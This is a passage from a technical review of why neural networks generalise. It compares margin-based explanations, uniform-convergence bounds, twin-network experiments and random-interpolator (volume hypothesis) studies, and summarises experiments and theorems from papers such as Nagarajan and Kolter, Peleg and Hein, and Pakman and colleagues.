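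3. After every step, rescale each layer's weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm.

Training with this loss targets a chosen margin instead of continually increasing the margin. The experiments therefore test whether the margin affects predictions, not whether gradient descent maximises it.

In their first experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks with 5,000 neurons per layer to fit 1,000 MNIST digits. When they left the weight norms uncontrolled and set targets of 1 for true labels and 10 for random labels, the network trained on true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins, as Bartlett and colleagues had found. They then fixed the weight norms and raised the target for random labels to 100. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalised margins, but it classified 10% of the test digits correctly, compared with 81% for the network trained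 on true labels.

The reversal is compatible with the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the test error, but it shows that the bound is useless here. The theorem also holds for randomly labelled data, on which every network has a test error of about 90%, so the bound for the random-label network must be at least about 90%. The true-label network has smaller margins, so its bound is no lower, although its actual test error is 19%.

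### Twins with equal margins

Farhang and colleagues next trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, weight norms and margins. In the first pair, both two-layer networks fitted the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin, and one also had to fit 1,000 other digits with random labels. Their margins on the 500 shared digits were nearly identical, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

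This experiment shows that such bad networks exist, and that the normalised margin on a training set is not enough to distinguish them from good ones. It does not show that gradient descent tends to find them in ordinary training, which does not include a thousand randomly labelled images.

The other twin study used only correct labels. For each pair, Farhang and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights for one network until it classified five MNIST images correctly, a procedure on which a rival explanation of generalisation is based. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's outputs on those images. The twins' margins differed by less than 0.01%.

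They made 1,000 such pairs at each of several widths from 500 to 7,000 neurons per layer, using seven-layer networks. On the task of telling zeros from ones, the two groups' average test accuracy differed significantly at some widths but not at others. Similar differences appeared for other pairs of digits and for photographs of dogs and ships. The learning problem is very small, with five training images, but the margin can explain little of the differences in accuracy.

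### Why bounds for all networks at once can fail

A bound that depends only on the normalised margin and holds for every network at once must allow for the worse twin's error of 65%, so it cannot guarantee the better twin's 19%. Bounds that hold for a whole set of networks at once rely on *uniform convergence*. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that restricting the set to networks that training actually produces does not always solve this problem.

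They began by measuring existing bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$ as the number of examples $n$ grew, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the training set cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60% or more. The bounds rose mainly because the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. These runs used one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

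Their theoretical example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label $y$, and a noise part with far more dimensions than there are training examples. After one pass through the data, the classifier's output is as follows.

- On a training example, the signal contributes $4y$ and the example's own noise contributes about $32y$, because the classifier has memorised it.
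- On a new example, the signal again contributes $4y$. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise and contributes little, so the prediction is nearly always right.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the output is about $4y - 32y = -28y$, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore misclassifies the whole training set once the noise is reversed. Noise and reversed noise are equally likely, so the altered dataset is as typical a sample as the original. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on the altered dataset, where its error is 100%, although its error on new data is close to zero. The bound on the gap between these two errors must therefore be close to 1, which makes it useless.

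Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons. The network learned to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of them, even though its test error was low and fell as the training set grew.

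The result applies to two-sided bounds on the gap, the kind that standard techniques provide. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Largest margins and merely large ones

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that margins can still guarantee generalisation in a setting of this kind if they are close to the maximum. Their inputs are $x = y\mu + \xi$, where $y$ is the label, $\mu$ is a fixed unit vector, and $\xi$ is random noise perpendicular to $\mu$, with length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Unlike in benign overfitting, all the labels are correct, but a classifier can still memorise the noise.

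With $n = 1{,}000$ examples, $d = 400{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the classifier $\mu$, which uses only the signal, has a normalised margin of 1. A classifier that uses only the memorised noise, $\sum_i y_i \xi_i$, has a margin of about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/n} = 2$. The best mixture weights the two in proportion to their margins and has a margin of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$.

| Classifier | Weight on the signal | Normalised margin | Share of the maximum | Error on new examples |
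|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 1 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Maximum margin | 0.45 | 2.24 | 100% | almost 0% |
| Noise only | 0 | 2 | 89% | 50% |
| Maximum margin with the signal reversed | −0.45 | 1.34 | 60% | almost 100% |

A larger margin does not always mean better predictions, since the perfect classifier has the smallest margin in the table. But a classifier must put some positive weight on the signal to exceed about 89% of the maximum margin. The memorised noise contributes very little on a new example, so even a modest weight on the signal is enough to predict the label. Glasgow and colleagues proved that any classifier with a margin close enough to the maximum has a very small test error, if $\sigma$ is small and $d$ is at least a large constant times $n$.

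The last row of the table shows why ordinary margin bounds miss this. A bound of the form $G/\gamma^p$, where $G$ does not depend on the classifier, must cover the classifier with the reversed signal if it is to work whether the signal points along $\mu$ or $-\mu$. Its value there must therefore be about 1. The maximum margin is only $1/0.6$ times the reversed classifier's margin, so the bound for the max-margin classifier is at least about $0.6^p$. With $p = 1$, as in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, it can guarantee no better than about 60% error for a classifier that makes almost no mistakes.

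A similar theorem covers two-layer networks on the four-cluster task, where leaky ReLU networks ended with a test error of 50%. The activation is $\max(0, z)^h$ with $1 < h < 2$, and training leaves the outgoing weights fixed. The result depends on the signal strength, $\kappa = n/(d\sigma^2)$. Above a threshold, every network close enough to the maximum margin generalises when the noise is small, but below it some networks arbitrarily close to the maximum have a test error of 50%. Solving Glasgow and colleagues' equation for the threshold gives $\kappa = 2^{1+2/h} - 4$, or about 1.04 for $h = 1.5$. Uniform convergence fails below $\kappa = 4$, so for $h = 1.5$ the new argument is needed to prove generalisation between 1.04 and 4. For the plain ReLU, both thresholds are 4, so there is no such range.

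These theorems are useful only if training gets close to the global maximum margin, which Lyu and Li's theorem does not guarantee. In the two-neuron ReLU example of Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow ended with less than half of the maximum margin. The controlled experiments do not contradict the theorems, because a network that can reach a target margin of 100 on random labels could presumably also reach it on true labels. The network trained on true labels to a target of 1 was therefore probably far below its maximum margin.

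### When test accuracy follows the margin

Farhang and colleagues also found a setting where raising the margin did improve predictions. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits and changed the normalised margin in three ways:

- by varying the scale of the starting weights, with a target margin of 1,
- by varying the target margin, with the same starting scale and no constraint on the weights,
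- by varying the target margin while holding the weight norms fixed, as in the full recipe.

In all three experiments, networks with larger normalised margins had higher test accuracy. The three curves of accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms nearly coincided. This is good evidence that the ratio matters, because an effect specific to the starting weights, for instance, would not explain why changing only the target gives the same curve.

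To explain both this result and the twins, they modelled a network as a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. An infinitely wide network with random weights is such a function. Suppose that the weights have scale $\tau$ and keep only those functions that output exactly $\gamma y_i$ on every training example. The output on a new input $x$ then has the distribution

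$$\mathcal N\big(\gamma\, C_1(x),\; \tau^{2L}\, C_2(x)\big),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the training data but not on $\gamma$ or $\tau$. The average prediction grows with the target margin, while the random variation around it depends only on the scale of the weights. The ratio $\gamma/\tau^L$ plays the role of the normalised margin and determines how often the variation changes the predicted label. For an input with $|C_1| = \sqrt{C_2}$, a random function from this set agrees with the average prediction 54% of the time at a ratio of 0.1, 84% at a ratio of 1 and 99.9% at a ratio of 3.

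On this account, functions that have a large margin but predict poorly are rare, and finding one takes a deliberate search, for example by adding random labels. The formula also implies that once the variation is negligible, accuracy is that of the average function, and raising the margin further does not change it. This may be why test accuracy did not improve in Lyu and Li's MNIST runs while the margin grew 21-fold, although their networks were not infinitely wide. With random labels the average function is useless, so even a large margin cannot give good predictions.

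The model predicts that averaging the outputs of $k$ independent functions has the same effect as multiplying the margin by $\sqrt k$, because averaging divides the variance by $k$. Farhang and colleagues tested this by training five-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with target margins between 0.001 and 10. Averages over many small-margin networks were as accurate as single large-margin networks, and the accuracy curves closely resembled those for samples from the Gaussian process. However, the model leaves out feature learning, because its $C_1$ is the prediction of a fixed kernel.

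### Starting points and optimisers

The bad starting points used by Liu and colleagues lowered ResNet18's test accuracy by about 29 points. In ResNet50, which they examined more closely, a bad start also led to larger weight norms and made the network easier to fool with small changes to the images. Both are signs of a small normalised margin, but the smaller margin need not be the cause of the lower accuracy, since the digit twins differed in accuracy by 46 points with nearly identical margins.

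The accuracy lost to a bad start also depended strongly on the rest of the training method. With momentum alone, ResNet18 reached 89.0% from the bad start and 89.2% from a random one. With data augmentation alone it reached 89.4% and 93.4%, and with weight decay alone it reached 83.2% and 87.4%. Combining any two of these nearly removed the difference.

Starting weights can harm generalisation even when no random labels are involved. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by a factor of 25. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, every run fitted at least 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this range almost unchanged. With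 Adam, the range shrank to 4.3 percentage points. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation gave 94.2% test accuracy whatever the starting scale.

The effect is in the same direction as in the MNIST experiments, but the cause may differ. These ResNets use batch normalisation, so the scale of most weights does not affect the output. However, each training step turns a larger weight vector less, so the networks may have stayed closer to their random starting directions. Das and colleagues tracked weight norms rather than normalised margins, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

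Other recent experiments also vary the training settings and measure the resulting margin instead of fixing it. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) trained wide two-layer networks with Muon and different amounts of weight decay. Normalised margins and test accuracy rose together as weight decay increased through a moderate range, but too much weight decay lowered both training and test accuracy.

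Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found no such agreement in ResNet-50 classifiers trained on images of clothing. They measured the path norm, which combines the weights along every path through the network, and divided it by the margin. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the path norm from about $10^5$ to about 0.1, and reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to $10^5$ or more. The ratio changed in a similar way, while test error barely changed. After the networks had fitted their data, the ratio fell under stochastic gradient descent but rose under Adam at the higher learning rate. In networks with normalisation layers, rescaling the weights can cause part of such a change without affecting predictions.

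### The causal claim that survives

A small normalised margin cannot by itself make predictions worse. If two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights are added to a network, their contributions cancel, so every output stays the same but the weight norm increases. Making these neurons' weights large enough brings the normalised margin arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction. Any effect of the margin on accuracy must therefore depend on how training chooses the network.

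The experiments of Farhang and colleagues support the claim that, when a network starts from random weights and trains on true labels, aiming for a larger normalised margin causes its test accuracy to improve, at least while the margin is small. But of two networks that fit the same data, the one with the larger margin does not always predict better, and networks with equal margins can differ in accuracy.

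The Gaussian-process account could be tested on networks whose output starts at exactly zero, such as the diagonal networks of Moroshko and colleagues. If a small margin does harm because the random starting function still affects the output on new inputs, most of that harm should disappear in these networks. In the kernel regime, the trained function would be proportional to the target margin, so changing the target would not change the predicted labels. If accuracy still rose with the target, the likely reason would be that larger targets force the network to learn features.

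## Random networks that fit the data: is gradient descent needed at all?

The *volume hypothesis* holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. If so, almost any method that fits the data will generalise, and the implicit bias of gradient descent explains little. This contradicts an assumption behind explanations based on margin maximisation, that training has to steer a network away from solutions that fit the data but generalise badly.

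### Guess and Check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis with *Guess and Check*, an algorithm that uses no gradients. The algorithm draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. The network it returns is a *random interpolator*.

Guess and Check is extremely slow. If the labels are random, a draw fits $n$ examples with an average probability of $2^{-n}$, or about one in four billion for 32 examples. True labels can be easier to fit, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with $n$. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of these weights fit the training images but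 misclassified all 10,000 test examples, yet Guess and Check found networks with test accuracy similar to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

This similarity depended on comparing only networks with similar training losses, computed after rescaling each layer to a fixed norm. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD "would perform much much better" without this grouping, because most random interpolators have higher losses after rescaling. Once the weights have a fixed norm, a low loss requires a large margin, so grouping by loss removes much of any advantage SGD gains from its margins. At most, the result would show that SGD has little advantage beyond the margin.

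Chiang and colleagues also found that random interpolators with lower rescaled losses had higher test accuracy. No optimiser had trained these networks, so this is evidence that the margin by itself carries some information about accuracy.

The experiments on larger training sets used other gradient-free methods, such as *pattern search*, which changes one weight at a time. These methods also matched SGD, but they search near a starting point and may have biases of their own. According to the slides, these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

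Some researchers use the term for a claim about single basins, the low-loss regions around individual trained networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which training on extra, wrongly labelled examples led to basins with much smaller volume. These measurements do not show how much volume good and bad interpolators occupy in total, because there could be far more small basins than large ones.

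### How many examples a random draw needs

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that random interpolators generalise if a random draw has a large enough chance of computing the true rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn network agrees with the true rule on every input. The proof treats Guess and Check as a choice from a list:

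1. Imagine drawing an endless list of networks before seeing any training data. Guess and Check returns the first one that fits.
2. A network that computes the true rule fits every possible training set. The first such network appears after about $1/p$ draws on average, so the algorithm rarely looks much further down the list.
3. A network with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
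4. Among the first $1/p$ networks, the expected number of bad ones that fit is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. This becomes small once $n$ exceeds $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$.

In the exact statement, for $p < \frac12$ and $\delta < \frac15$, the error rate is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Because of the logarithm, even a tiny $p$ can be enough. If $p = 2^{-1000}$, about 14,000 examples guarantee an error below 5% with 99% confidence, although finding the true rule by guessing would take about $10^{301}$ draws. The share of bad interpolators shrinks exponentially with more examples, so an algorithm that fits the data can then generalise badly only if it is strongly biased towards them.

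In a large network, $p$ can be much larger than the number of weights suggests, because many weight settings compute the same simple function. Suppose that each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. Let the true rule be a two-layer network with $k^*$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, and let the random network have $k$ hidden neurons. The random network computes the true rule if $k^*$ of its neurons copy those of the smaller network and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of these other neurons can be anything, so

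$$p \;\ge\; Q^{-(d k^* + k)}.$$

With $d = 784$, $k^* = 10$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $Q = 4$, the bound requires about 123,000 examples for an error of 10% and 99% confidence. An argument that counted all 785,000 weights would require nearly 11 million. Doubling the width of the random network raises the requirement only to about 137,000.

In deeper networks the advantage is smaller unless each neuron also has its own scale factor, so that setting one parameter to zero switches the neuron off. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound for ResNet18 on ImageNet would match the actual error of 30% if a network with an eighth as many channels (about 241,000 parameters) classified the images perfectly, but nobody knows whether such a network exists.

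Unlike Lyu and Li's theorem, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A small network cannot compute random labels on a large dataset, so $p$ is so small that the bound is vacuous.

When the weights are continuous, the chance of copying a weight exactly is zero, so the proof uses a margin. For two-layer leaky ReLU networks, Buzaglo and colleagues assumed that the smaller network has a margin both at its output and at each hidden neuron. Slightly different weights then still label every training example correctly. A larger margin allows a wider range of weights, so the bound requires fewer examples. For Gaussian inputs, however, they found margins close to the limits of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

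### The dispute over small training sets

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They trained LeNet on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 interpolators for each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With He initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights according to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, since the scale of a layer does not affect which class a bias-free ReLU network predicts.

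Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as SGD has fitted the data, and training almost stops while the margin is still small.

Peleg and Hein checked whether SGD moves towards unusual interpolators by starting it from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary random weights. So on this task, networks as good as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training data.

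Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss, which was to divide the network's outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This product can greatly overestimate how fast the output changes with the input, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest gradient with respect to the input that they measured on any training or test image. The result estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary, which they call the *geometric margin*. At a fixed loss, random interpolators had seemed to improve with width under the old scaling, but they got worse with width under the new one.

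Average test accuracy does not depend on either scaling. As width increased, it rose clearly for SGD but stayed about the same for Guess and Check. The probability that a random draw fits the data also stayed about the same. The geometric margin grew strongly with width under SGD but only slightly under Guess and Check. Adding layers lowered accuracy for Guess and Check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged for SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for very small training sets.

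The larger margins are a plausible reason for SGD's advantage, but another experiment by Peleg and Hein suggests that they are not the only one. After a single epoch, the rescaled losses of SGD-trained networks were distributed much like those of random interpolators, yet among networks with similar losses, the SGD-trained ones were more accurate on average.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method from statistical physics. For networks with up to a million parameters, they estimated the *entropy*, which is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the highest-entropy states generally performed better on test data than the networks SGD found. According to the version published in 2026, this advantage was larger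 in narrower networks.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) applied the same idea to grokking and found a stronger advantage. Its optimiser, based on the sampling method, removed the delay before generalisation and found good solutions with a large weight norm. This agrees with other evidence that networks can grok without a falling norm.

Guess and Check accepts any network that classifies the training data correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss. This difference may matter for classification with cross-entropy, because a low loss requires a large margin if the weights stay within a fixed range. A typical low-loss network could then generalise well even if a typical network that only classifies the training data correctly does not.

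### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the conflict might instead arise because typical interpolators improve relative to trained networks as the training set grows. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues had used many more.

To study sizes in between, they used networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. The volume of a set of networks is then the number of networks in it. Their base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, which allows about $10^{22{,}866}$ settings of the weights. The task was to sort images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes, given 30, 300 or 600 training images.

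Guess and Check is hopeless at these sizes. Pakman and colleagues instead used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which estimates $g(A, Q)$, the number of networks that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. It begins by setting every $g(A,Q)$ to 1 and a factor $f$ to $e \approx 2.7$, and then repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in most runs).
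2. Compute the new network's accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. If the current estimates put 100 times as many networks at the new accuracies as at the old ones, the walk moves there only one time in a hundred.
4. Multiply the estimate $g$ for the accuracies of the resulting network by $f$, and record a visit there.

Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises its $g$, which makes further visits less likely. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces $f$ by its square root, resets the visit counts and continues. When $f$ is almost 1, the values of $g$ are approximately proportional to the number of networks with each pair of accuracies.

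To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a range about ten percentage points wide. Several walks covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 27 days.

Among the networks without training errors, $g$ peaks sharply at one test accuracy. A random interpolator would almost certainly have an accuracy close to this peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the peak accuracy with that of binary networks trained by a gradient-based method. The table gives both accuracies in per cent, with random interpolators first and full-batch training second.

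| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

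For the base model on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 percentage points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. It is smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every model and dataset, but it never closes. Most of the narrowing happens before 300 images. Training on small batches gives smaller gaps in most cases, but these gaps grow slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six rows.

The gap may also narrow partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leaves less room for a large gap when both accuracies are high. Measured by the ratio of error rates, the gap widens on MNIST, where the base model's random interpolators make 1.7 times as many errors as its trained networks at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio also rises for the other two MNIST models, but it falls for all three Fashion-MNIST models, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base model. The results therefore only partly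 support the idea that random interpolators catch up as the training set grows.

The networks are also small and unusual. Both versions of gradient training used Adam, so the gaps do not measure the bias of plain gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of random networks to compute simple functions. Generalisation depends on the true rule as well as on the training set, so a large volume helps only when the true rule is one of the functions that the architecture favours.

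### Theorems on width, depth and exact recovery

In matrix factorisation, such a preference can depend strongly on the network's width and depth. The network multiplies its weight matrices together, sometimes with a non-linear function in between, and the product has to recover an unknown matrix from incomplete measurements. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check generalises worse on this problem as the weight matrices get wider, and better as their number grows. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof for a standard model that Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

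A small example without non-linearities shows why such effects can occur. Suppose the unknown matrix is two-by-two, every entry is 1, and we know three of the entries. The matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, and the rank stays one only if the fourth entry is 1.

Consider the product of a $2 \times k$ and a $k \times 2$ matrix with random Gaussian entries. If $k = 1$, the product always has rank one, so any draw that matches the three known entries also gets the fourth right. As $k$ grows, with the product scaled to keep the size of its entries fixed, the four entries become nearly independent, so matching three of them gives almost no information about the fourth.

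Multiplying many random matrices has the opposite effect. Each additional $2 \times 2$ Gaussian factor typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. After ten factors the ratio is about one in a thousand, so the product is close to rank one. If the inner matrices are $100 \times 100$, halving the ratio takes about 140 factors. A random product therefore favours low rank only if its depth is large compared with its width. This preference helps when the unknown matrix also has low rank, but not otherwise.

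The pattern is different for image classifiers. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, random networks that fit the training data were about as accurate when made wider and less accurate when made deeper. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, greater width improved accuracy in five of six cases, and greater depth had mixed effects.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that a random interpolator can recover the true rule exactly from finitely many examples. The theorem concerns regression and makes these assumptions:

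- The network's output is an analytic function of its weights and inputs, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. This allows activations such as tanh but excludes ReLUs.
- Some setting of the weights computes the true rule exactly, and the labels contain no noise.
- The inputs come from a continuous distribution.
- The algorithm draws from the set of exact interpolators with a probability density, so it cannot concentrate on a lower-dimensional part of the set.

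Let $D$ be the number of parameters and $D_0$ the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the true rule. With at least $D - D_0 + 1$ training examples, a randomly chosen network that fits them all has zero error on new data with probability 1.

Each example adds one equation, which removes one dimension from the set of wrong solutions, but the correct solutions satisfy every equation. Eventually the wrong solutions have a lower dimension than the correct ones, and a random draw has zero probability of picking a wrong one.

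For example, let the model be $ax + b\sin(cx)$ and the true rule $x$. The model equals the rule when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, for any $c$, so $D = 3$, $D_0 = 1$ and the theorem requires three examples. Two examples, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, still allow $x + b\sin(\pi x)$ for every $b$. These wrong solutions form a line, as the correct ones do, so a random draw may land on either. A third input drawn from a continuous distribution will almost surely not be a whole number, and so will rule out every solution on that line with $b \neq 0$.

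For deep linear networks, the number of examples needed is at most one more than the number of parameters in the smaller network that generates the labels, however large the trained network is. Yoshida and colleagues confirmed this with Guess and Check, accepting networks with a small but non-zero training loss. Guess and Check was too slow for LeNet on MNIST, so they mostly sampled with Adam. That experiment therefore cannot show that the optimiser is irrelevant, although they report similar results with pattern search.

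The theorem does not carry over to classification, where interpolating an example requires only that the output have the right sign. This condition is an inequality, and small changes to the weights usually preserve it, so additional examples shrink the set of interpolators without lowering its dimension.

### Volume, margin and other biases

For a linear classifier, typical interpolators and the max-margin one can predict very differently. Suppose there are 100 training examples in a million dimensions, and new examples come from the same distribution. Suppose also that multiplying each input by its label gives vectors of length 1 that share a weak signal, so the average inner product between different vectors is 0.001.

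The SVM solution is close to the sum of the 100 vectors. On a new example, the signal contributes $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ and the noise only about 0.01, so the prediction is almost always right. A random interpolator with Gaussian weights contains about 0.8 times that sum, but also has random weight in all the other directions. Its signal is about 0.08 and its noise about 1, so it is right only 53% of the time.

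In this example, the optimiser's bias accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, but margin maximisation late in training does not. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weight vector is already a multiple of the sum of the 100 vectors. The accuracy depends on gradient descent starting with no weight in directions absent from the training data and adding none there.

Random networks that fit the training data do much better than chance, and optimiser bias cannot explain this. With 600 MNIST images, the base model of Pakman and colleagues is 75% accurate when drawn at random and 88.5% accurate when trained, compared with 10% for guessing. With 30 images, the figures are 28.5% and 58.7%. In these networks, the architecture and the data account for most of the improvement over guessing at 600 images, but the optimiser accounts for more than half of it at 30. Nobody has made such a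 comparison for a large modern network.

Margin maximisation is one possible explanation for the optimiser's contribution to generalisation. SGD finds larger geometric margins than random sampling does, and larger margins go with higher accuracy even among randomly sampled networks that fit the data. But Peleg and Hein found that SGD kept an advantage at similar rescaled losses, and networks that Farhang and colleagues matched for margin still differed in accuracy at some widths. Lyu and Li's limit also requires the weights to grow, so it cannot explain the gaps in binary networks, where they cannot.

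Binary networks would still allow a cleaner test of the margin, because all weight vectors of a given model have the same length and their margins can be compared without rescaling. One could extend the Wang–Landau count to record the margin as well as the two accuracies, then compare a trained network's test accuracy with the typical test accuracy of interpolators that have the same margin. If the two were equal, the margin would be enough to explain the advantage of training. If the interpolators' accuracy were lower, gradient-based training would have to favour some other property that helps prediction.
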